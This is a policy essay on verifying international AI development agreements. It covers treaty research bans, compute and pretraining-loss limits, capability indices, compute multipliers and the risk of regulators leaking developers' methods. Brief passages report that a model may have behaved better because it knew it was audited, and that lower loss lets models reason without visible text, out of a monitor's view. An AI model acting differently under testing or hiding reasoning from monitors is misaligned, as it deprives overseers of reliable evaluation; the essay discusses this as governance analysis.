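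A research ban is difficult to verify. Scher (2025) called this one of the plan's weak points in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty. Verification would become even harder once AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors could no longer focus on a limited number of human experts.

Checking the code of large training runs would help detect some secret research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. A secret group could therefore invent a method on chips that nobody monitors. But it would probably want a large cluster to get the method's full benefit, and most large clusters would be under inspection. If inspectors found an unfamiliar technique in the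 training code, they would have evidence of illegal research as well as a reason to stop the run. The check would not catch a government that both develops and uses the method in secret data centres, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge.

### An exempted run with an unlisted technique

Suppose a company wants to train a medical model called Willow, which would compare a patient's scans taken over many years to predict disease. Training would take 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the limit. The company has invented a form of attention suited to long series of images, and small trials suggest that it has a compute multiplier of 3. The technique is not on the list.

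The Director-General approves a medical exemption, and neither country vetoes it. The inspectors then read the code and find the new form of attention. They could require the company to replace it with a listed form, but Willow would then need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much, for the same result. A rule meant to limit AI capabilities would increase the compute used for a harmless model, and the company would have to seek an exemption for the larger run and pay for it.

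The company could instead ask the technical body to add its technique to the list. The body would have to judge whether the technique also helps general-purpose models, as a form of attention probably would. The small trials would be poor evidence, because a compute multiplier can change with scale. A large trial would be more informative but would itself need approval.

Listing the technique would affect more than Willow. If it worked equally well for general models, another developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to match a run that now takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 used. To offset this gain, the technical body would have to lower the limit to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP for everyone. Other developers would also need to know what the new entry meant, so the company would probably lose its secret.

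A better solution would be to approve the technique for Willow alone. The draft does not mention entries limited to one developer or purpose, but the technical body might be able to create them, since it maintains the list. Inspectors would then have to make sure the company did not reuse the technique in a general model.

The company may already have broken the agreement. Its work was medical, but a threefold reduction in compute might count as "dramatic" under Article VIII. Governments would have to penalise banned research and set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. The draft does not guarantee immunity to a company that uses this channel, so the company would have a strong reason to disguise the technique in its code or abandon it quietly. Protecting companies that report promptly and honestly would make the declarations more reliable.

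Even an approved run could be delayed. Suppose that in Willow's third week the pretraining loss suddenly rises. The company could reduce the learning rate, which sets how far each step adjusts the parameters, if the technical body had approved this change in advance. Switching optimisers would probably need new approval from both inspectors, even if the new one was on the list. Thousands of expensive chips might sit idle while the company waited.

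### Agreements based mainly on compute

Other proposals require much less information about methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on pretraining compute as a stand-in for measures it considers ideal, such as international approval of a developer's safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe). It says the field doesn't yet understand AI safety well enough for such measures. Inspectors could enforce this limit without knowing whether a technique was new, but it would not reflect gains from reinforcement learning or distillation.

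*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Pause Button" that would work mainly through hardware. Chips would count their operations and stop at a limit, or need a new licence after using up an allowance. Registers would track who made and owned the chips. A panel of experts would revise the compute threshold when broad tests showed that a model had reached a given level of performance with less compute than before.

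The panel would not need to know how the developer made its model more efficient, which is an advantage. However, it could act only after the developer had trained the model and the panel had test results for it. A developer with an unpublished method could stay ahead of the threshold by keeping its best model private.

New methods can also weaken the hardware controls. The Pause Button proposes limiting how fast chips can exchange data, so that nobody can combine many of them for a large training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues report that researchers at Google DeepMind have since trained models using about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, with comparable performance. A verifying body that knew nothing about training methods might keep trusting a limit that no longer worked. This is one reason for the MIRI draft to cover ways of dividing training among chips.

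*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more flexible because it describes tools for checking rules and leaves the choice of rules to governments. Verifiers would confirm that declared programs account for all large-scale use of AI chips, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. The paper's definition of code includes architectures, optimisation algorithms and hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training. Governments could therefore use the same system to enforce rules about listed techniques or only a compute limit.

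The paper's main gap is small projects, which it deliberately leaves out to avoid intruding on them. By the MIRI draft's estimates, 1,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days, well short of several months on thousands of chips. As methods improve, projects of this size would produce more capable models.

| Proposal | Knowledge of methods it needs | What it could miss as methods improve |
|---|---|---|
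| MIRI draft | All training code for reported runs, compared with a list | Training in secret data centres; runs below 10²² FLOP |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Depends on the rule; verifiers can check code confidentially | Capable models from smaller clusters or shorter runs |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Little, for a limit on pretraining compute | More efficient pretraining; gains from later training |
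| Pause Button | Little beyond test results | Efficient models that the panel has not tested |

How much governments need to know about methods under a treaty depends partly on how long it is meant to last. A threefold improvement over one year would be manageable if governments had set a low compute limit with some room to spare. Over ten years, the same rate would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 59,000. The MIRI draft is for a halt that could last decades, so it is understandable that it addresses methods. MIRI's *Summary* calls limits on large training runs "a solid start" but says they are not enough on their own.

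In an early stage of MIRI's suggested path to a treaty, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual disclosures about the purpose, capabilities and hardware of important AI systems, explicitly excluding model weights and algorithms. Full access to training code would come only with the final agreement, after the two governments had some experience of working together.

### Delay, disputes and lost safety research

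Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors' decision or for adding a technique to the list, though the draft sets short deadlines elsewhere, such as five days for a country to answer a complaint. A developer with a cluster sitting idle during the wait would want similar limits here.

Disputes could last much longer. If the Chinese inspector refused an American company's run, the United States could take the matter to the Executive Council. But the council needs consensus to act, so China could block a decision against its inspector. The United States could do the same if the American inspector refused a Chinese run. Either country could use safety as a pretext to hold back the other's medical or car companies. Requiring written reasons and a neutral technical review would make this harder, though neither country is likely to give up its veto.

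The harm to safety research may be the most serious, because the halt is supposed to give researchers time to make AI safe. The carve-outs name safety evaluations, which test models, but not new ways of training safer ones. Suppose researchers found a reinforcement learning method that made models less likely to deceive their users. It would be a new training algorithm, so they could not use it in a run above 10²² FLOP until the technical body had listed it. They could try it on small models without approval if Article VIII allowed the research, but the results might not apply to large ones.

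The technical body would also struggle to separate safety from capability. Reinforcement learning from human judgements made models both better behaved and much more useful. An inspector who saw it for the first time could reasonably have approved it for improving safety or refused it for increasing capability.

Losing safety research could also shorten the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between rival countries in which the supply of compute keeps growing, so a secret advance takes less time to reach the frozen frontier the longer the pause lasts. In the model, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if the countries also do matching safety research and can verify it. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on the model's assumptions, but the results suggest that a slow, expensive system for approving techniques could undermine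 the pause it was meant to protect.

A narrower test might avoid some of these drawbacks. In the 2026 paper, Scher describes a review that would accept a technique if it was already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Willow's new form of attention would probably still fail, because general models could use it. A new way of correcting for differences between hospital scanners would pass, and the company would not have to wait for the technical body to add it to a list.

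## Could other information replace a declaration of methods?

A regulator could measure what a developer's models can do instead of requiring the developer to declare its methods. Two models with the same abilities pose roughly the same danger, even if one has a more advanced design. Officials would also hold fewer secrets and would not have to guess a model's abilities from its architecture, which even specialists do badly.

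This only works if the measurements are good. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track for the role governments and companies expect of them. In November 2026, researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Tests also require a model that is at least partly trained. For these reasons, OpenAI has proposed relying partly on pretraining loss, a simpler number that developers can obtain earlier.

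### How developers calculate pretraining loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text that the model has not seen, takes the negative logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

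loss = −(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ

n is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the correct token i. A correct token given a probability of 90% adds 0.11 to the sum, one given 50% adds 0.69, and one given 1% adds 4.6. Researchers also call the result cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

A developer can report this number without describing the model at all. It also needs no test questions, only text.

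### Pachocki's case for common limits

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Base models have been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning. Pachocki describes pretraining as "training a compressor". A model that predicts text well could store that text in less space, and it has to learn the regularities behind the text to predict it well. On this view, prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly draw out abilities that pretraining already created, so surprising new abilities come mainly from lower loss.

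The evidence is OpenAI's own history, which 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, summarises:

| Loss on OpenAI's test data | What appeared at about that level |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective reasoning through a written chain of thought |
| Below 0.8 | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to a series of open mathematical problems |
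| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | Further abilities that Pachocki expects but cannot name |

Pachocki's other reasons, as 机器之心 reports them, are practical: loss sums up broad ability in one number, reaches a ceiling more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, and can indicate abilities nobody has thought to test. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, which is useful if that stage is risky.

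Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on loss "and other measurements". They would not go below a given loss until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. Once that milestone was reached, developers would agree on the next limit. They would also set shared standards for evaluating these models and for trying to find flaws in the safety arguments made for them.

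Pachocki thinks this is urgent because AI has started to contribute design ideas for pretraining and, he forecasts, could help produce a burst of fundamental advances as early as 2027. But according to *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026), he attributes this year's faster progress mainly to long-running research and investment in compute, and only a small part of it to automation by AI.

Pachocki concedes several weaknesses. Companies use different test data, so their loss figures are hard to compare. Loss does not directly measure performance on real tasks, and it misses gains from later training. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a given text, and near that minimum a tiny reduction might bring a large gain in ability.

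### The acceleration in OpenAI's curve

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. The figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. A fit with two straight lines shows loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased internal model, whose loss in November was 0.732. From there, loss would reach 0.70, the top of Pachocki's window, in about two and a half months at the new rate, compared with about 17 months at the old one.

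The curve does not show why the loss fell faster. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) suggests an ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the faster fall partly reflects OpenAI catching up and may not last. The measurement could also be wrong. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, starting with GPT-4o, in how its models split text into tokens. Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

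Cotra and colleagues discuss what additional data would help settle the interpretation, and Raschka would like to see the same plot against training FLOP. That plot would be especially useful to a regulator. A compute threshold would have detected the change if loss fell because OpenAI used much more compute. If loss fell at constant compute, the cause was better methods or better data, and officials would have to ask which.

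### Kaplan's three objections

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but gave three reasons why it would make a poor limit.

One is that loss does not register reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared it with Anthropic's internal capability index, a single score that combines a model's results on many benchmarks. The figures below are those that 机器之心 took from Kaplan's charts:

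| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the 22-point gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz similarly finds that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, and concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later training.

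A defender of Pachocki could answer that reinforcement learning needs a good base model, so limiting the base model would eventually hold back reinforcement learning too. That may be true, but the effect could come too late. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human.

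Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make its loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. Developers usually lower the loss near the end of pretraining by adjusting the parameters in smaller steps. A developer could change that schedule, train the model on additional objectives, or use text diffusion, which repeatedly refines a whole passage instead of predicting one token after another. It could also let the format of the test text differ from that of the training text. Any of these might raise the reported loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. Customers do not pay for low loss, so the higher figure would not hurt the company. To lower its score on a capability index, however, the company would have to sell a worse product or cheat on the tests, and an auditor is more likely to notice cheating.

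Larsen and colleagues give a crude example of how a model's loss can understate its capability. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives probability zero to every token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but they would probably miss subtler ones.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining could push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller, cheaper base models. They might also move ordinary next-token prediction into the later stage, which the limit would not cover. Kaplan thinks relying more on reinforcement learning is more dangerous, because intense optimisation magnifies any mistake in how a task is rewarded. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports Anthropic's evidence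 that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan supports this with automated audits that scored four models for misaligned behaviour, where a lower score is better. All four went through the same later training. The scores fall as the base model gets stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence because it covers only four models from one company, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better just for the audit.

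Lower loss also carries a risk. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan acknowledges this but expects the monitoring models to improve along with the models they monitor. Neither company has shown which effect is larger. On present evidence, the table is the most convincing part of Kaplan's case, and the claim about alignment is the least convincing.

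### Why two companies' figures cannot be compared

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 has a loss of 0.237, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan as saying that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own data in its own units. The difference between the two figures therefore does not mean that Fable is three times better at predicting text.

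A model's average loss per token depends partly on its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Smaller tokens are easier to predict, so a model that uses them has a lower average loss even if it understands the text no better.

The difference can be large. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* found that a single file of computer code came to 681 tokens for GPT-5.x and 1,178 for Claude's newest tokenizer. Suppose an OpenAI model and a Claude model predict this whole file equally well, each with a total loss of 518. The averages would be:

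OpenAI: 518 / 681 tokens ≈ 0.76 per token

Anthropic: 518 / 1,178 tokens ≈ 0.44 per token

Under a common limit of 0.70 per token, the OpenAI model would pass with some room, while the equally good Claude model would far exceed the limit. OpenAI employees replied to Davidmanheim that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was not hard. The obvious adjustment is to divide by characters instead of tokens. The file has 2,888 characters, so both models would score about 0.18 per character.

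The test text is harder to deal with because OpenAI's comes from its own codebase, which it can't reasonably give to a competitor. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the leading companies. An authority could keep the dataset secret and run each base model on it, which would require access to the model but no description of it.

Even then, the score would depend on the training data. If two equally able models were tested on the same computer code, the one trained on more code would probably have the lower loss. Patel and Han (2026) faced this problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, when they trained small models with each year's best public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Because the datasets differed, they could not compare the models by their loss on a fixed text, so they used ten question-answering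 benchmarks instead.

An official enforcing a loss limit would therefore need to know the tokenizer, the training objective, how the developer ended pretraining, and roughly what the training data contained. Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to read the pretraining algorithms and datasets, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They also warn that it may be unclear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might switch to predicting several tokens at once because this works better, and its loss figure would change as a side effect.

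Limiting loss therefore still requires a fair amount of disclosure, which it was supposed to make unnecessary. Davidmanheim still thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, and Larsen and colleagues would welcome a limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worry more that developers would keep inventing better methods during the pause without using them. Capabilities could then jump if the limit were later relaxed or broken. An authority that saw only loss figures would not know how many unused methods had accumulated.

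### Capability indices

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model, including a capability index. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, which uses the statistical method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes it as a form of item response theory. Exam designers use this theory to compare students who answered different questions. A simple version is:

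expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how sharply scores rise with capability. With s at 0.1, a model 10 points above a benchmark's difficulty would score 73%, and one 30 points above it would score 95%. Another 10 points of capability would add only three percentage points, so a benchmark's scores barely distinguish between models far above its level. The index therefore relies on harder benchmarks for stronger models, which works only if people keep writing them.

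Once a model exists, an index of benchmark scores is probably the best substitute for a declaration. It would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5 without anyone explaining how OpenAI trained either. But scores are hard to interpret without knowing which benchmarks were used and how the models were tested. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. In Kaplan's comparison, Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. A regulator would at least have to specify which tools each model gets and how much text it may produce before answering.

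That last condition may matter a great deal. OpenAI's loss has broken from its earlier trend, while ECI and a second index, MCI, have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible explanation from METR, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR offers this only as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, two models could have the same score under one output limit and quite different scores under another.

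Officials may also need to know a developer's methods in order to interpret a trend in its models' capabilities. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attributed the second change to AI agents speeding up research, but nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic had simply adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year later. A speedup from agents could mean progress will keep accelerating, whereas adopting reinforcement learning would have raised the rate of progress only once. The scores fit both explanations, so an official could tell which was right only by knowing what changed in Anthropic's training.

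### A declared compute multiplier

A developer could also declare how much its methods help without revealing what they are. The authority would multiply training compute by the declared compute multiplier to get what researchers often call effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The invented model Larch used 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and its finer division of experts has a multiplier of 1.5. Its effective compute is therefore 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold for systemic risk. From this figure, the official would learn that Larch deserves more attention than its raw compute suggests, without learning anything about its experts.

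The multiplier means little unless the developer also states the baseline and the scale at which it was measured. Larch's developer could have a method like the one in Davidson's example, with a multiplier of 1.1 in small runs and 4 in large ones. It could then truthfully declare the multiplier from its small trials, which would give effective compute of 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the larger multiplier would give 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An authority would have to require either tests near the scale of the final run, which are expensive, or a curve showing how the multiplier grows with scale.

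It would also have to specify whether better data counts. Patel and Han found that from 2019 to 2025, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while better models and training recipes reduced it by a factor of only 3.7. They used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, far below the frontier, so the balance may differ for large models. Still, a developer that declared a multiplier for its "algorithms" alone might leave out the larger part of its advantage.

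Developers would have a strong incentive to declare a low multiplier. To check it, someone would have to train one model with the method and one without, which requires knowing the method. A multiplier could shorten the file an authority keeps, but inspectors would still sometimes have to see the secret method.

### AI-led research and the use of compute

In September 2026 Anthropic proposed tracking how a company works rather than how any one model performs. An authority could use the proposed measurements of AI-led research, oversight and compute allocation to tell when new methods are about to arrive faster, which it can't do with a loss figure or a benchmark. The measurements wouldn't show how dangerous a particular model is.

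A company can report the share of its research done by AI without naming any technique, but outsiders would have difficulty judging the claim. The best evidence about the speed of research apparently often reveals its content. After METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, for example, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers.

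Compute allocation seems easier to report, since a company can count chip-hours, but it is hard to categorise the work that the compute was used for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want to limit the compute that companies spend on improving capabilities, so they need a definition that companies cannot evade by relabelling their work. Suppose a developer uses 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model to notice its own mistakes. The developer could call this safety work, although the model would probably also become better at programming. An adjudicator who knew only the project's name could not decide whether it should count towards the limit.

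Westover and Sheffield prefer to count work as capabilities work when its classification is unclear. They note that the simplest rule would count everything an AI company does. Officials could apply that rule without knowing the company's methods, but companies would lose the freedom to put their remaining compute into safety. The more kinds of work a rule exempts, the more officials have to understand about how each project works.

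### Rules triggered by the company

Governments could also regulate AI companies rather than individual models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that the frontier moves too fast for thresholds based on a model's characteristics, even ones that adjust over time. It would base regulation on the corporate entity, a concept "unlikely to go out of fashion so rapidly". It also recommends a "macroprudential" approach, a term from banking supervision for watching risks to the whole system as well as to individual firms.

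Recent events have strengthened this argument. A company could not avoid such a rule by training more efficiently, as Anthropic has stayed below the 10²⁶ FLOP thresholds. The rule could also cover models that a company never sells. Kaplan's charts include an Anthropic model from November 2026 that scores 186.3 on the company's index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest public model. Anthropic already uses the unreleased model internally, but a duty that begins when a model goes on the market would not cover it.

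An authority would need companies' accounts, and perhaps records of their chip purchases, to decide which ones to cover. It would need no information about their methods, so company-level regulation is the least intrusive of the substitutes. But officials would still have to decide what to ask of the covered companies, and they could demand a full description of their methods or nothing at all.

Like Anthropic's proposed revenue and spending tests, such a trigger would miss small companies with efficient methods. It would also be of little use for an exempted run under a moratorium, because the authority would already know the applicant's size and would have to judge one particular run before there was a base model to measure or a finished model to test. The only substitute available by then would be a compute multiplier from smaller trials, which inspectors could not check without seeing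 the method.

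## What is the danger of one body holding many developers' methods?

An authority that read the methods of every leading developer could end up knowing more about how to build frontier AI than any one of them. If its files leaked, whoever obtained them could combine the best ideas of companies that have worked hard to hide them from one another.

### How a method differs from a model's weights

Security researchers first concentrated on protecting weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, set out five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay from Situational Awareness published the same year, argued that key algorithmic secrets also needed protection, and that leading AI companies compared their security with that of ordinary start-ups. RAND turned to methods in *Securing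 AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), for which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues consulted 20 experts and adapted the five levels to techniques and design know-how.

The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte. A company can keep a model's weights on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves them. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte would take more than 11 days. Copying a two-page description of a method, which is about five kilobytes, would take a few thousandths of a second.

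A thief may not need to copy anything to steal a method. DeepSeek balances the experts in V3 essentially by adjusting each expert's score slightly after every training step. An engineer could remember that after one reading and explain it in conversation. Specialists told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that even the attention mechanism behind the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Some methods are harder to steal, such as a custom training system with tens of thousands of lines of code. But the study found no strong link between a method's value and how easy it is to protect.

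Nobody can reliably recall a stolen model or method, but a model goes out of date as better ones appear, while a method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The RAND study gives the example of someone stealing reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. The theft would not have given them a working model, but they could have used the technique to make each of their later language models much more useful.

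Methods are less useful than weights to a thief with few resources. A stolen model can run on a handful of chips, but using a stolen training method takes enough chips, data and skilled engineers to train a model. The theft would therefore mainly benefit rival companies and governments that already have these resources, whether they steal the methods themselves or buy them from the thief.

### What the secrets are worth

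Suppose a thief has 10²⁵ FLOP to spend and steals a method with a compute multiplier of 3. The thief can now train a model that would otherwise have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One can also express the gain as time:

head start in months = 12 × ln(m) / ln(g)

Here m is the compute multiplier and g is the factor by which everyone's methods improve in a year. If methods improve threefold a year, a multiplier of 3 is worth 12 months of progress. If they improve sixfold a year, it is worth about seven months.

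Several methods may be worth much more together than separately, because independent multipliers multiply. Suppose companies A, B and C each have a method, with multipliers of 3, 2 and 1.5 respectively. The head starts below are calculated first for threefold yearly progress, then for sixfold.

| What the thief steals | Combined multiplier | What 10²⁵ FLOP is then worth | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|
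| A's method | 3 | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 12 or 7 months |
| All three, but B's removes the same waste as A's | 4.5 | 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 16 or 10 months |
| All three, fully independent | 9 | 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 24 or 15 months |

Even company A, which has the best single method, could triple its efficiency with the other two files. This is one reason an authority's collection would be more tempting to a thief than any developer's own records. The collection would also show which techniques several developers had adopted separately, which no single file could show. If four of five developers used the same unpublished technique, a thief could be fairly confident that it works at large scale without running a large trial.

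Stealing these methods would save enough money to justify a serious attack. If a training run costs $300 million, methods that make training three times as efficient would let a thief get the same result for $100 million. RAND describes a standard operation by a leading state hacking group as equivalent to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million, and thinks the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 of these a year. The $200 million saved on the first model would be 20 times the $10 million budget.

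### How the secrets could get out

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal methods, including targeting an extra copy that is less secure than the original. A filed declaration is an extra copy. Suppose hackers have a 5% chance each year of stealing methods directly from each of five developers, and a 5% chance of breaking into an authority that holds files from all five. If these risks are independent, filing roughly doubles each developer's annual risk, to 9.75%. The chance that thieves get all five developers' methods within a year rises from about one in three million to 5%.

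The experts in the RAND study worried most about people, including staff who give away secrets in casual conversation or at conferences. They thought even an amateur with a budget of $1,000 could learn secrets from former employees. An authority would have the same problem with its own staff. An official who had read five developers' files would be a very attractive hire for a sixth, and could share the methods from memory without taking any documents. The authority could bar its experts from joining AI companies for several years after they leave, but it might then struggle to recruit people who understand the methods.

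Governments that belong to an international body could misuse the information it holds without anyone breaking in. The draft treaty would give what inspectors learn to both the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues accept the risk of leaking sensitive information as a drawback of their plan. A government could pass a foreign company's method to its own developers or to a secret military project. The company would struggle to prove this, because some training methods leave no obvious sign in the finished model and the government could say that its own researchers had the same idea.

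An authority could also favour one developer even if it kept every file secure. An inspector who has seen how company B prevents a particular training failure might tell company A to make the same change before its run can go ahead, giving A part of B's secret, perhaps without intending to. Officials could also favour a company deliberately, by approving its technique in a week and spending months asking questions about a rival's. The rival could hardly challenge this, since the evidence for unequal treatment would be in the other company's confidential file.

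If a secret became public, the damage would go well beyond the company that lost it. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, warns that people may eventually be able to train dangerous models on consumer hardware. It therefore suggests limiting the publication of algorithms that make training much more efficient or allow decentralised training. It also wants an international agency to approve large training runs. If that agency had to read developers' code to do so, it would be collecting the kind of knowledge that PauseAI wants to stop from spreading.

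### How a leak could defeat a moratorium

The draft treaty lets people use up to 16 H100 chips outside declared facilities, enough to reach 10²² FLOP in about a week. If methods that together made training nine times as efficient leaked, the same chips could do in a week what now takes 9 × 10²² FLOP. To restore the original protection, governments would have to lower the limit to about two chips, which would bring many small businesses and university departments under inspection. The effect would probably be smaller than this, since many methods help less at small scale.

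A leaked method for spreading one run across many small clusters could be worse, because each cluster would be legal on its own. Governments could limit the memory in unmonitored clusters. They could also ask internet providers to look for suspicious flows of data, but Barnett thinks a competent group might evade those checks.

A moratorium would also make stolen methods more valuable. Normally, competitors match or surpass most secret methods within a few years. A ban on research would slow this down, so the methods would stay useful for longer. Companies that obeyed the agreement could not use a leaked technique unless it was on the approved list, while a government running a secret project could use it immediately. A leak would therefore help cheats most, and the agreement depends on each side believing that the other isn't getting ahead.

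### Breaches of regulators' systems

Hackers have already obtained companies' confidential files by attacking a regulator. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency told BioNTech that someone had gained access to documents about the COVID-19 vaccine BioNTech had developed with Pfizer. BioNTech's *Statement Regarding Cyber Attack on European Medicines Agency* (2020) says the documents were on the agency's server and that the attackers had not breached either company's systems. Mezher's *Cyberattack* (2021) reports that the attackers also reached documents from Moderna, a competitor. Zachar's *Pfizer/BioNTech vaccine data modification and leak (2020)* cites press reports that Russian and Chinese hackers had targeted the agency.

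This is probably the closest precedent for an AI authority, because rival companies had sent their secrets to the same place and their own security made no difference. Some of the documents also appeared online, and Mezher reports that the agency found someone had deliberately manipulated them. A thief could similarly alter a stolen AI declaration to make it look as if the developer had hidden a dangerous capability. The developer might then have to publish part of its real declaration to prove the forgery.

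Hackers breached the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners, an organisation of state insurance regulators, in June 2026. SC Media's *NAIC confirms cyberattack after ShinyHunters claims 3.1TB data theft* (2026) reports that they used a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's PeopleSoft software, and had compromised more than 100 organisations by the time Oracle released an emergency fix. The association confirmed that the hackers stole insurers' credit rating data, public financial reports and technical files, but denied their claim to have personal information. Attacks like this also weaken the assumption in the example above that the risks are independent, since developers and their regulator may rely on the same software.

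The European Commission's record is more directly relevant because its AI Office can request developers' documentation under the AI Act. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Commission disclosed three cyber incidents in 2026. The first, in January, involved Ivanti software. In March, attackers broke into the Commission's Amazon cloud account and may have stolen internal data, although *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (Bloomberg, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying that the Commission's internal systems were unaffected.

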